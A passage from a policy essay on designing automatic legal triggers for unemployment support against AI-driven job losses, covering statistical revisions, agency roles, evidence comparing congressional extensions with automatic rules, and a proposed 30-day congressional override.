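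### When the statistics change

The law should also provide for changes to the series it relies on, such as the Census Bureau's new wording of its AI question. After such a change, the trigger should stay in its current position until the statistical agency publishes a conversion between the old and new series. Preparations would continue if they had already begun and wait otherwise. A deadline of about six months would prevent a slow conversion from disabling the trigger.

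The law should handle ordinary revisions more simply, by using the first published figure and never requiring repayment. If a state's unemployment rate is first published as 6.6 percent and later revised to 6.3, a program with a threshold of 6.5 percent will have started by mistake. Such mistakes will sometimes happen under this rule, but people will be able to rely on the payments.

### Who decides, and whether a rule is better

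The body that measures the indicator should be separate from the one that spends the money. A statistical agency could publish the figure, and the Labor Department could then have ten working days to confirm that it had crossed the threshold, with no power to weigh other considerations. This would avoid a long delay like the one over ChatGPT's designation in the EU. Casar's bill leaves more room for judgment. According to PRIA, the Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency. Mass unemployment might well count as one, so a future administration could suspend the tax just when it was meant to rise.

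Evidence on unemployment benefits partly contradicts Bores's view that freedom from "political discretion" is a strength of his triggers. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues compared their automatic rules with the extensions that Congress passed between 2001 and 2015. For the same total cost, Congress paid benefits when the labor market was weaker on average. Legislators can consider everything they know about a recession, not only the indicators chosen in advance for a rule.

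Congress's record looks worse to people living on the benefits, because emergency benefits lapsed seven times between 2002 and 2012 and again at the start of 2021. In January 2014 the maximum extension fell from 67 weeks to none. In an MIT News article, Jonathan Gruber, one of the study's three economists, argues that this uncertainty is itself harmful. He says automatic triggers would remove it for little extra money, since Congress usually extends benefits anyway.

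The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) disputes that automatic programs would be cheap. Unemployment benefits cost a record $900 billion during the pandemic, and AEI calculates that the triggers proposed by Senators Ron Wyden and Michael Bennet would have significantly increased payments both then and in the Great Recession. The two findings are compatible because the cost of an automatic trigger depends mostly on how generous the program is. Gruber and his colleagues simulated paying benefits for longer, while AEI describes the senators' plan as a permanent revival of the pandemic expansions.

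Congress's good timing may not carry over to AI either. It responded to recessions that everyone could see, whereas AI might reduce hiring slightly each year without creating a crisis that forces a vote. Congress has also never had to decide when to prepare for job losses that may not happen, and it is likely to put that off when it is under pressure to deal with existing problems.

The law could give Congress some discretion by letting the trigger take effect unless Congress votes within 30 days to stop it. Congress could then block a false alarm, such as one caused by a change in a survey question. If Congress were deadlocked, benefits would start on schedule, whereas now a deadlock can make them lapse.
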